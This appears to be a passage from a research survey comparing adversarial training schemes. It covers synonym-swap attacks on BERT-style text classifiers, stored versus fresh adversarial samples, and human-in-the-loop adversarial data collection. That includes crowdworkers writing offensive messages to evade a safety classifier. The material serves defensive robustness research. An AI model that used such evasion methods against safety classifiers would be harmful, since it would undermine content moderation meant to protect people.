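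Steering can also make labels wrong. A PGD sample stays within ε of a photograph with a known label, but a generator has no such limit. If it is steered only toward images that the classifier gets wrong, it can produce an object that doesn't match the intended label. *HiGFA* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that such mismatches easily occur even without a search for errors. An image labelled "Red-winged Blackbird" may lack the red shoulder patches that define the species, and training on it teaches the classifier a mistake. In the paper's comparison, one method that relies on simple text prompts lowered accuracy on dog breeds from 84.1 to 83.1 percent, while AutoAugment raised it to 84.6 percent.

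Their remedy uses a classifier to keep the generated image true to its label. In the last stages of denoising, the classifier guides the image towards a higher probability p of the intended class, with a strength proportional to 1 − p. Once the classifier is confident, the text prompt and the object's outline regain influence and restore variety. Too much classifier guidance makes the image collapse. The classifier is trained on the original photographs and then frozen, so the method protects labels without targeting the current model's errors. Searching for those errors would push the image towards a lower p, where hard examples and mislabelled ones are difficult to tell apart.

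### Diversity from epoch to epoch

Li, Qiu and Spratling tracked AROID's three objectives throughout a CIFAR-10 run. The augmented images became more vulnerable to attack and less familiar to the frozen classifier, while the policy spread its probability more evenly across augmentations, so hardness and diversity rose together. For one image they followed, sharpening became more likely over time, and large erasures were rare until the learning rate dropped at epoch 100.

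However, the training procedure has opposing effects on diversity. It directly rewards an even policy, and it reduced the penalty on unfamiliar images from 0.4 to 0.1 during the run. In addition, the diversity measure describes the policy's probabilities, not the distances between the images it produces.

Dong, Deng and colleagues measured the distances between PGD perturbations at only one point in time, on an ordinary network. Indirect evidence suggests that perturbations from different restarts may become more alike during adversarial training. The FGSM run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied had closely aligned gradients across the perturbation budget before it collapsed. When gradients are aligned in this way, attacks from different starting points tend to end in the same corner of the budget. The perturbations also change slowly from one epoch to the next, as Yang and colleagues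 found for text.

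## When do fresh samples beat a fixed augmentation scheme?

Li, Qiu and Spratling found that AROID's augmentation policies worked almost as well when reused from an earlier run. Storing the adversarial samples themselves would save far more computation. A few experiments have compared stored and fresh samples directly, and their results differ widely.

### Synonym attacks on text

Ivgi and Berant made the most thorough comparison, on three datasets: SST-2 (short sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a Wikipedia paragraph). The attacks may replace up to 10 percent of the words with synonyms. Random search draws 1,000 permitted rewrites and keeps the one for which the model gives the true label the lowest probability. TextFooler, an earlier attack, is greedy, so it makes the best swap it finds at each step. BFF, their own attack, keeps a ranked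 list of unfinished rewrites and can go back to one it passed over.

In the paper's example, one word swap in a review lowers the probability of the true label to 0.60, and another lowers it to 0.65. Every rewrite that fools the model builds on the second swap. A greedy search continues only from the first and misses them all, while BFF goes back to the second when the first fails. To save computation, BFF masks each word in turn to find the position that most affects the prediction, then tries synonyms only there.

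The comparison also includes fixed augmentation, which uses random rewrites chosen without running the model, and FreeLB, an online method that perturbs word embeddings along the gradient. An example counts towards robust accuracy only if the model still classifies it correctly under attack from both BFF and TextFooler, each of which can call the model up to 2,000 times.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time on IMDB |
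|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | ×1 |
| Fixed, 1 random rewrite per example | 83.5% | 50.3% | 52.2% | ×1.5 |
| Fixed, 12 random rewrites per example | 84.2% | 60.1% | 63.0% | ×11.5 |
| Offline, TextFooler | 83.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% | ×56.1 |
| Offline, BFF | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | ×60.0 |
| Online, FreeLB | 82.1% | 62.5% | 55.8% | ×1.8 |
| Online, TextFooler | 84.0% | 67.4% | 65.3% | ×58.0 |
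| Online, random search | 84.9% | 68.5% | 66.0% | ×249.3 |
| Online, BFF | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | ×270.7 |

On IMDB, twelve random rewrites beat one rewrite found by offline BFF search and took less than a fifth of the time. Ivgi and Berant conclude that the common practice of offline search "seems misguided". Part of the advantage comes from quantity, since a single random rewrite gave 50.3 percent, less than offline BFF. But eight random rewrites gave 60.9 percent, slightly more than twelve, so adding more would probably not have reached the 78.9 percent of online BFF.

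The schemes used different amounts of compute. Online BFF took 4.5 times as long as offline BFF and almost 24 times as long as twelve random rewrites. The two TextFooler runs on IMDB are a fairer comparison because they took nearly the same time, and fresh samples did better by 18 points. FreeLB also made fresh samples, and it beat every fixed and offline scheme on IMDB in less than twice the baseline's training time. Most of the compute in online augmentation therefore goes to the search. On BoolQ, though, FreeLB did worse than the offline attacks.

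Ivgi and Berant also ran each search both ways, which comes closest to isolating freshness. The next table gives accuracy under BFF alone.

| Search used in training | IMDB, offline | IMDB, online | BoolQ, offline | BoolQ, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.9% | 68.5% | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| TextFooler | 52.5% | 69.7% | 61.5% | 65.3% |
| BFF | 58.6% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 69.0% |

On IMDB, using fresh samples mattered more than search quality. Switching from stored to fresh samples added 16 to 20 points with every search method, while switching from the weakest search to the strongest added about 6 points with stored samples and 10 with fresh ones. The gains on BoolQ were much smaller, and one figure is doubtful. Random search with fresh samples scored 60.1 percent against BFF alone but 66.0 percent in the main results, which should be no higher because they require an example to withstand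 TextFooler as well.

The size of the attack space may explain the differences between datasets. An SST-2 sentence has about 28 permitted rewrites on average, so twelve of them cover a good part of the space. A BoolQ paragraph has about 4 × 10²⁵ and an IMDB review about 2 × 10⁶⁴, so any stored set can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Online BFF leads offline BFF by 0.7, 6.4 and 24.6 points respectively, so its lead grows with the size of the space. However, this is a comparison of only three datasets, which also differ in task and, for BoolQ, in the network used.

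The online models also resisted a genetic attack that none of the models had seen in training. Against it, online BFF reached 81.9 percent on IMDB and offline BFF reached 64.1 percent. However, some of the training samples may have had wrong labels. Graduate students labelled BFF's rewrites less accurately than the originals, by 2 points on IMDB and 5.5 points on BoolQ.

### When stored samples do harm

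Offline augmentation at least helped in those experiments, but *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) reports a case where it was worse than no augmentation. The models predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. An attacker can change six numerical fields, such as age and working hours, by up to ε standard deviations each. For the offline scheme, Rivas and Frank made ten PGD copies of every record against an ordinarily trained model and added them to the original data. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Random guessing scores 50 percent.

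| Model | ε | No augmentation | Ten frozen copies | Online PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 | 76.45% | 69.56% | 74.02% |
| Logistic regression | 0.1 | 73.08% | 54.98% | 73.28% |
| Logistic regression | 0.3 | 64.12% | 29.58% | 71.88% |
| Small neural network | 0 | 78.27% | 78.61% | 77.53% |
| Small neural network | 0.1 | 73.77% | 34.12% | 76.61% |
| Small neural network | 0.3 | 62.75% | 4.45% | 74.20% |

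At ε = 0.1, the logistic regression trained on frozen copies scored 18 points below the one trained online. But online training beat no augmentation by only 0.2 points, so nearly all of the gap arose because the frozen copies lowered the score. Online training helped more at ε = 0.3, where it added 7.8 points.

A likely explanation is that the worst perturbation of a linear classifier depends only on the label, so the shift reveals the label in ten of every eleven training rows. A new model can lower its training loss by using the shift to predict the label. That reverses some weights, as in the cycle that Balcan and colleagues proved, and a fresh attack exploits the reversal. This could also explain why the small network kept its accuracy on clean data while its accuracy under attack fell to 4.45 percent. Rivas and Frank did not test this explanation.

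Their control also covers only one dataset, and they kept only the averages for the frozen-copy models, so nobody can check how much the runs varied. Ten copies per record is also a lot, especially if the copies were identical, as they would be if the attack started from the record itself, like their online training attack. Ivgi and Berant added only one stored rewrite per review, and the swapped words differed from review to review, which gives a model less of a pattern to exploit.

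### Stored samples with a different training loss

Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, found that stored samples can be enough if the model uses them differently. Their method attacks a tenth of the training sentences during the first epoch and keeps the results. It then trains on the ordinary loss plus λ times a measure of how far the model's internal representations of the attacked sentences lie from those of the originals. The preferred measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

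MMD² = E[k(h, h′)] + E[k(a, a′)] − 2E[k(h, a)],

where h and h′ are representations of original sentences, a and a′ are representations of attacked ones, and k is a similarity score that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. If all the originals sat at one point and all the attacked sentences at another with a similarity of 0.37 to it, MMD² would be 1 + 1 − 0.74 = 1.26. It reaches zero when the two sets have the same distribution.

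The next table shows results for BERT on MR, a set of single sentences from film reviews. PWWS is an attack that takes its synonyms from a dictionary.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PWWS | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Stored TextFooler samples as extra data | 85.6% | 21.0% | 11.8% |
| Stored TextFooler samples, ℓ2 distance penalty | 85.4% | 14.6% | 8.0% |
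| Stored TextFooler samples, MMD penalty | 85.8% | 37.8% | 39.0% |
| Fresh embedding perturbations (FreeLB++) | 84.2% | 26.6% | 16.4% |

The stored samples did not improve robustness when used as ordinary training data. With the MMD penalty, samples from the same attack nearly tripled accuracy under TextFooler, to well above that of FreeLB++, which makes new perturbations for every batch. Generating the samples and training on them took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training, while FreeLB++ took 12.7 times as long.

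Formento and colleagues also tried generating new samples in every epoch and saw no significant improvement. This is the strongest evidence that fresh samples are unnecessary, but it is limited. They give no figures, tested only one model on one dataset, MR, and did not try new samples for every batch. MR consists of short sentences, as does SST-2, on which Ivgi and Berant found little benefit from fresh samples. The 39 percent accuracy reached with alignment is also still less than half of the clean accuracy.

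### Attackers who cannot adapt

One-time augmentation has done best against transferred attacks, where the attacker generates samples against a substitute model without access to the target. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) call their version data-centric robust learning (DRL) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. For CIFAR-10, they generated 100,000 PGD samples against substitute networks before training, then trained for 30 epochs on these and the 50,000 original images.

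The samples stay fixed, but the choice among them does not. After each batch, DRL updates a confidence score for every pair of an original image x and its altered version x′:

M = ½ [ (p_y(x) − max_(i≠y) p_i(x)) + (p_y(x′) − max_(i≠y) p_i(x′)) ],

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to class i and y is the true class. If the true class leads by 0.5 on the original and trails by 0.3 on the altered image, M is 0.1. The next epoch uses the 50,000 pairs with the lowest scores. DRL thus keeps some of the adaptation of online training at almost no cost, and with this selection the models were more accurate on both clean and transferred samples.

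On a ResNet-18, DRL reached 88.8 percent accuracy against QAA, a strong transferred attack, compared with 77.1 percent for PGD training. DRL's clean accuracy was also higher, at 86.5 versus 78.9 percent. By the paper's count, DRL generated 150,000 images and PGD training generated 5 million.

The model was thus more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, as in label leaking. It may have learned to identify the true class from the kind of perturbation substitute networks produce. If so, its advantage should shrink as the attacker learns more about the finished model. Yang and colleagues ran tests that can check this.

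| What the attacker can do | DRL accuracy, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| Transfer PGD samples, knowing only the original training images | 88.4% |
| Also knows the stored adversarial samples | 67.6% |
| Also knows the stored samples and the training loss | 42.5% |
| Query the finished model up to 100 times (Square Attack) | 45.4% |
| Query the finished model up to 2,500 times (Square Attack) | 4.2% |

Square Attack uses only the model's output scores, and with enough queries it removed nearly all the protection. Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who knows both the samples and the loss an extreme case, unlikely in practice, but Square Attack needs neither. In You and Lee's comparison, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-10 kept 48.3 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack. Adding a defence that alters the output scores to mislead attacks like Square Attack raised DRL's accuracy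 to 76.9 percent, but that defence would not stop an attacker who has the weights.

This supports the explanation that fresh samples matter most when the attacker can adapt to the finished model. Ensemble adversarial training also fits, since samples from frozen networks protected against transferred attacks but not against iterative attacks on the model's own weights. SemRoDe fits less well, because stored samples still helped a great deal even though its attackers queried the finished model. Stored samples can therefore be useful against adaptive attackers, and their value also depends on how much of the attack space they cover and what the loss trains the model to do.

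### A generator trained in advance

A compromise is to store a network that generates perturbations instead of storing the perturbations. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a network to take an image and return, in one pass, a perturbation that raises a classifier's loss. The classifier's weights are reset at random at the start of every epoch and then held fixed, so that the generator cannot specialise in one model. After ten epochs, they freeze the generator, called the Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA), and use it like any other augmentation.

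On CIFAR-10, UAA combined with two fixed augmentations reached 92.3 percent clean accuracy and 48.8 percent under PGD in about seven hours. PGD training took almost eleven hours and reached 78.5 percent clean accuracy and 68.0 percent under PGD. Wang and colleagues present this as a practical trade-off, but the measurements are hard to trust. Their PGD-trained model scored 68.0 percent under PGD but only 49.0 percent under FGSM, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. Soft labels alone raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.4 to 43.5 percent for one fixed augmentation, which looks more like gradient masking than robustness. They did not run AutoAttack, so it is not yet known how much protection UAA gives.

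### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers often omit how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 published robust image models. The gap is the robust model's clean accuracy minus an ordinary model's. The same-architecture column includes only models for which Bunzel found an ordinary result on exactly the same architecture.

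| Dataset and budget | Exact matches | Mean gap, same architecture | Mean gap to the best ordinary model, all robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points | −7.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points | −12.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points | −17.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points | −29.5 points |

The same-architecture gap is the better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models are often much larger or have seen far more data. It is still approximate, since Bunzel took the ordinary results from other projects with their own training recipes. The gap has narrowed for the strongest models on CIFAR-10, partly thanks to generated images. The ten most robust entries there average 93.65 percent clean accuracy. Only two of the robust models beat their architecture's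 ordinary result, each by about 0.4 points.

The loss of clean accuracy is much smaller outside images. In Ivgi and Berant's tests, online BFF raised clean accuracy from 93.4 to 94.2 percent on IMDB and from 84.5 to 86.5 percent on BoolQ, and lowered it by 0.2 points on SST-2. On the census records, online PGD lowered it by 2.4 points for logistic regression and 0.7 for the small network. One plausible reason is that a review with a few words replaced by synonyms still resembles the text a classifier will be used on, while a PGD image has a noise pattern that cameras do not produce.

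AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), addresses that mismatch. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using averages taken over a batch. Clean and adversarial images have different averages, so mixing them gives the layers statistics that suit neither. AdvProp gives the adversarial images their own normalisation layers during training, shares all the other weights, and afterwards uses only the normalisation layers for clean images. On ImageNet, this raised the clean accuracy of a large network, EfficientNet-B7, by 0.7 points, and it also helped on corrupted images. AdvProp was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images, so these gains are not evidence that the network withstands PGD.

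### Corruptions and shifted data

Natural corruptions do not adapt to the model, so fixed augmentation should do comparatively well against them. Results from Yang and colleagues support this. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a Wide ResNet with AugMix scored 90.4 percent, compared with 83.5 percent for a leading adversarially trained model. Combining AugMix with stored adversarial samples raised the score to 92.4 percent. Stored samples without AugMix scored only 80.3 percent, so the fixed augmentation contributed more than the stored samples did.

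Samples made against the model can still help if the attack makes the right kind of change. In *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared several methods for training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. SIN trains on photographs repainted in other styles, and DeepAugment passes photographs through distorted image-processing networks. Discrete adversarial training (DAT) compresses each image into discrete codes and attacks those instead of the pixels.

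Zhang and colleagues tested each model on a fixed set of corrupted images and on images that a generator had altered to raise that model's loss. The generator stops altering an image when at least two of three large pretrained models no longer recognise the original class.

| Training | Clean images | Fixed corruptions | Images generated against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 39.2% | 30.6% |
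| SIN | 76.2% | 45.2% | 30.6% |
| AugMix | 76.7% | 48.3% | 38.9% |
| DeepAugment | 76.3% | 52.6% | 33.2% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 76.7% | 58.1% | 42.6% |
| DAT | 76.6% | 68.0% | 52.6% |

SIN gained 6 points on the fixed corruptions but nothing on images generated against the model. On those images, AugMix kept most of its gain, while DeepAugment kept only a small part. A fixed scheme can help even when the test adapts to the model, but its score on a fixed benchmark does not measure how much.

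DAT did best on both tests without losing clean accuracy. However, its lead on generated images may be partly an artefact, because the test, like DAT, alters images through a generator's internal codes. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with four other kinds of generator and found the same ranking among the remaining methods, but they left out DAT.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on data from a new source, a trade-off discussed in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. The risk comes from spurious correlations, in which a feature accompanies a class in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose a classifier separates seabirds from land birds. Beak shape always identifies the class, but small pixel changes can disguise it. The background, water or forest, matches the bird in 90 percent of the training photographs and is too large for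 those changes to hide. Adversarial training then makes the model rely less on the beak and more on the background, so it misclassifies seabirds photographed inland.

The effect reverses if the reliable feature is large and the spurious feature is faint. The attack can then disguise the spurious feature, so the model learns to ignore it and does better on new data. Fresh samples do not change this, because they target whatever can be altered within the perturbation budget, which may not be what differs between data sources.

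### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Cost | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed augmentation | Low per sample; ×11.5 on IMDB with twelve rewrites | Natural corruptions; some synonym attacks, especially on short texts | Does not target the model's own errors |
| Offline adversarial augmentation | One search per stored sample; ×60 on IMDB with BFF | Transferred image attacks; some synonym attacks | Nearly useless against repeated queries in DRL's test; harmful on the census records |
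| Stored samples with aligned representations (SemRoDe) | About ×3.4 on MR | Several synonym attacks, including ones not used in training | Most attacks still succeed on BERT |
| Precomputed generator (UAA) | About two-thirds of PGD training time in its strongest version | Not established | No test with AutoAttack |
| Online augmentation with one gradient step | About ×2 for FGSM | Small perturbations, while training stays stable | Catastrophic overfitting |
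| Online augmentation with a multi-step search | About ×(k + 1) for PGD-k; ×270.7 on IMDB with BFF | Attacks adapted to the finished model, within the training budget | Lower clean accuracy on images; uneven results on corruptions and new data |
| Adversarial samples with separate normalisation (AdvProp) | Extra attack steps during training | Natural corruptions, with higher clean accuracy | Not designed to withstand adversarial attacks |

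## What happens when people write the samples?

Each round of dynamic adversarial data collection has four steps:

1. People write inputs that they expect the current model to get wrong.
2. The model answers at once, and a writer whose input fails to fool it can try again.
3. Other people check the label.
4. Developers retrain the model on all the data collected so far and start the next round against the new version.

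A single round is therefore offline adversarial augmentation with people as the attack.

### An offensive-language classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, applied the method to a classifier that flags offensive messages. They started with a BERT model trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. In each of three rounds, workers wrote 1,000 offensive messages that the current classifier marked as safe. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier.

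In the first round, 74 percent of the workers' attempts got past the classifier. This fell to 31 percent in the second round and 18 percent in the third. Of the messages written without a classifier, 18 percent contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6 percent in the first adversarial round and 1.2 percent in the third. The word "not" appeared in 2.8 percent of the messages written without a classifier and 9.8 percent of those from the third round.

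The table gives F1 scores for the offensive class. F1 is high only if the classifier catches most offensive messages and flags few harmless ones as offensive.

| Test messages | Original classifier | After 3,000 ordinary messages | After 3,000 adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Written without a classifier | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Written to fool a classifier | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

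Each kind of training data worked best on its own kind of test, and adversarial training lowered the score on the Wikipedia comments by five points. The original classifier scored zero on the adversarial messages by design, because every message had to fool it.

Retraining also introduced new errors. The first-round classifier scored 32.1 on the third round's messages, while its successor, which the writers had been trying to fool, scored zero. Some of those messages therefore fooled the newer classifier but not the older one.

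The improvement did not extend to replies within a conversation, where 77 percent of workers' attempts got past the latest classifier. For example, a few words of encouragement are harmless alone but harmful as a reply to someone asking whether to hurt themselves.

### Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the method on a larger scale for natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether a passage implies a second sentence, called the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Writers received a passage and a target label and had up to five tries in the first round, or ten in later ones, to write a hypothesis that the model would misclassify. Two other people checked each misclassified hypothesis, and a third settled any disagreement.

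| Round | Model attacked | Training examples | Verified model errors | Average tries per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 45,460 | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 100,459 | 8.6% | 6.4 |

RoBERTa is a stronger successor to BERT, so the drop after the first round does not show how much the new data helped. The third round is more informative, though it added passages from news, fiction and other sources. The error rate on that round's Wikipedia passages alone fell to 6.9 percent.

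Nie and colleagues also replaced part of the ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data. Accuracy on the third round's examples rose from 27.1 to 42.0 percent, but accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI, two large NLI datasets collected without a model, changed by half a point or less.

Writers also changed their methods. Reasoning about numbers and dates appeared in 38 percent of sampled examples from the first round but 10 percent of those from the third, although the new passages may explain part of the drop. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) predicts that writers will try many kinds of reasoning at first and then settle on those that the particular model handles poorly. If so, the data could become less diverse over time.

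### Twenty rounds on ten passages

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens over many rounds by making the problem much smaller. It used ten passages from old books, covering science, biography, history and fiction, and only two labels, implied or not implied. Three separate groups of workers each wrote 550 hypotheses a round for 20 rounds. One group saw no model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that was updated after every round. At least three other workers labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label.

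The main test used about 1,000 hypotheses that experts wrote for the same passages without a model. Training on ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but that accuracy then levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on data from the updated-model group was the most accurate, at 84.4 percent, compared with 93.2 percent for people. It made 26 percent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model was about 79 percent accurate. The model trained on data from the frozen-model group scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant.

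To see why, Wallace and colleagues compared equal numbers of hypotheses from each group.

| Measure | No model | Frozen model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other hypothesis | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Syntactic complexity | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

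The count of two-word sequences is weak evidence of diversity, because the updated-model group also wrote hypotheses that were a fifth longer. The similarity score, which measures shared word sequences, should depend less on length. By that measure, trying to fool a frozen model made the samples slightly more alike, and only trying to fool the updated model made them more varied. Syntactic complexity also kept rising over the rounds with the updated model but stayed roughly constant in the other two groups.

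The last row measures how well a model can guess the label without reading the passage, using only clues in how people write true and false statements. Both adversarial groups left fewer of these clues.

The samples were partly specific to the model the writers had attacked. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on each dataset, it reached 83.1 percent accuracy with ordinary data, 84.6 percent with frozen-model data and 85.8 percent with updated-model data. The ranking was the same as for the attacked model, but updated-model data had a smaller advantage over ordinary data, producing 16 percent fewer errors.

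Each adversarial example also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider the method better value because ordinary data had stopped helping. But the benefit did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside NLI tests, all three final models scored about the same as the model they started from.

### Helping writers find different errors

Each writer has a limited number of ideas, so Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, gave writers different kinds of help while building a German hate-speech dataset. In the first round, the writers wrote freely, and in each later round they had a different starting point. In the second round, they checked machine translations of English examples that fooled the classifier. In the third, they reviewed newspaper sentences that the classifier had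 flagged as hate speech, nearly all of which were false alarms. In the last, they edited difficult examples to reverse the label.

The table shows how much 800 training examples from each round added to accuracy on HateCheck, a separate test suite. Without the new data, accuracy was 76.8 percent.

| Source of the 800 examples | Hate speech in that source | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 46.0% | +2.8 points |
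| Translated examples | 73.6% | +1.2 points |
| Newspaper sentences | 1.5% | −2.1 points |
| Edited examples | 39.4% | +1.3 points |
| All four sources | 42.4% | +9.8 points |

The full training set of 7,701 examples produced a gain of 12.2 points, and a mixture of 800 examples produced four-fifths of that. Part of the mixture's advantage may come from its balance of labels, since two of the sources had lopsided labels. But free writing was just as balanced and helped far less, so variety probably mattered too. Goldzycher and colleagues did not collect new ordinary data for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain required an adversary.

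*Models in the Loop* (2021) offers writers machine-generated questions as starting points for their own. It selects questions that question-answering models get wrong.

### A randomised comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, got less encouraging results from a single round. They randomly assigned workers to three groups to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a different model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. Everyone received the same base pay, and workers in the first two groups earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model. The study involved 984 workers and cost about $50,000.

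The next table shows RoBERTa's exact-match scores after training on 11,300 questions of each kind. An exact-match score is the percentage of questions for which the model picks out exactly the right words. "All attempts" is a random sample of the questions workers wrote to try to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded.

| Test questions | Only questions that fooled BERT | All attempts to fool BERT | Written without a model |
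|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Written to fool BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| DROP (also written adversarially) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial data improved performance on adversarial tests but reduced it on most others. The pattern was similar for BERT, which did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary data, by more than 10 points on six of them.

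Keeping only the successful attacks usually made results worse, probably because it distorts the mix of questions. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of those written without a model began with "when", compared with 103 of all attempts to fool BERT and 50 of the successful ones. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers had little reason to ask about them. But a new model trained on those questions still has to learn about dates. Adding the original training data restored some of what was missing. On both SQuAD and TriviaQA, the model trained on all attempts then came within 1.3 points of the one trained on ordinary questions.

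Wallace and colleagues suggest that more rounds could overcome this problem. Their results partly support that, since ordinary data also gave better results in their first four rounds. But their frozen-model group faced the same model for all 20 rounds, which amounts to one long round, and its data still gave better results than ordinary data by the end. The number of model updates therefore cannot explain the whole difference between the studies.

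The amount of data per passage may matter more. Wallace and colleagues ended with about 700 examples per passage, while Kaushik and colleagues had about three. Hundreds of examples probably cover the easy cases, but when there are only three, every hard question takes the place of an easy one that the model may still need.

The studies also used different tests. Training for 20 rounds brought a gain on new hypotheses about familiar passages, but none on data from other sources. Most of the losses in the randomised study were on questions from other sources. More rounds may therefore prevent the harm that Kaushik and colleagues found, but these experiments do not show that extra rounds make a model more robust to new data distributions.

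### Why progress can stall

Kiela and colleagues hoped that repeated rounds would create a "virtuous cycle" of harder data and better models. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes the method as an attempt to make good use of a feedback loop in which models influence the data that later models learn from. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) study mathematically whether an idealised version of such a loop keeps improving the model.

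In this model, people find every input that the current classifier gets wrong. The next classifier trains on a mixture of the original data and all the error sets found so far. Each classifier may still get a share e of its training mixture wrong. The final prediction is a majority vote of all the classifiers.

Three rounds reduce the error from the order of e to the order of e² if the original data represent the inputs of interest. Suppose e is 5 percent and every part of the mixture has equal weight.

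- The first classifier gets at most 5 percent of inputs wrong.
- The second trains on a mixture that is half original data and half the first one's errors. If it gets at most 5 percent of the mixture wrong, it gets at most 10 percent of either half wrong. The first two classifiers therefore share errors on at most 10 percent of 5 percent, or 0.5 percent, of inputs.
- The third trains on three equal parts, so it gets at most 15 percent of each earlier error set wrong. It shares errors with the first classifier on at most 0.75 percent of inputs and with the second on at most 1.5 percent.

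The majority is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, which is at most 2.75 percent of inputs, or 11e².

Further rounds may not improve on this order of error, because the classifier can forget earlier samples. If the mixture has 20 equal parts, each error set makes up 5 percent of it, so a new classifier can get an entire old set wrong and still meet its 5 percent limit. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds and any choice of weights, there are problems on which the error can stay at e²/8 or more. Keeping the old samples stopped the cycle in the two-feature game, but it does not guarantee steady progress here.

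This does not contradict the gains that Wallace and colleagues saw well after round three. A round in the theory reveals every error, while a practical round of 550 hypotheses reveals only a few, so one theoretical round may correspond to many practical ones. For e = 5 percent, the 2.75 percent guaranteed after three rounds is also far above the lower limit of about 0.03 percent, and that limit describes a worst case. To see whether stalling is common, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process by reweighting existing examples from CIFAR-10 and SNLI. The error levelled off above zero on both, even though they had kept only examples that a single classifier could get right.

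Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose 40 of 1,000 inputs have labels chosen by coin flip, and a classifier gets 1 percent of the others wrong. It will make about 10 real errors and disagree with about 20 of the random labels. The randomly labeled inputs are 4 percent of the data but account for two-thirds of the apparent errors, and the classifier learns nothing useful from training on them.

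Shirali and colleagues describe a more elaborate design that can do better. They run three rounds, treat the majority vote as one classifier, and repeat the process against its errors, for nine rounds in all. This reduces the error to the order of e³, but the design is harder to organise and also has a limit.

### Generating more samples from a few human attacks

Language models can now do much of the writing and checking. In *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes hypotheses, the current classifier filters out those it labels correctly, and three other language models must all agree on the label. A selection program groups the remaining errors by type and learns which groups improve the classifier most. Accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.6 percent on SNLI and from 75.0 to 81.0 percent on Adversarial NLI. The 75.0 percent starting figure is surprisingly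 high. Nie and colleagues measured 31.1 percent for a larger RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, so the two sets of results are probably not comparable.

In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) started from human attacks and also used human attacks as the test. They trained a text generator on the first round of Adversarial NLI and used its output to train a BERT classifier further. Their simpler method gives the generator a passage and a label and has it imitate the human hypotheses. The other method, ICE, adds a small classifier that steers each new word towards the intended label. ICE mostly recombines phrases from the human attacks.

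The table shows accuracy on human attacks. The classifier had not trained on anything from rounds 2 or 3, and random guessing would score about 33 percent.

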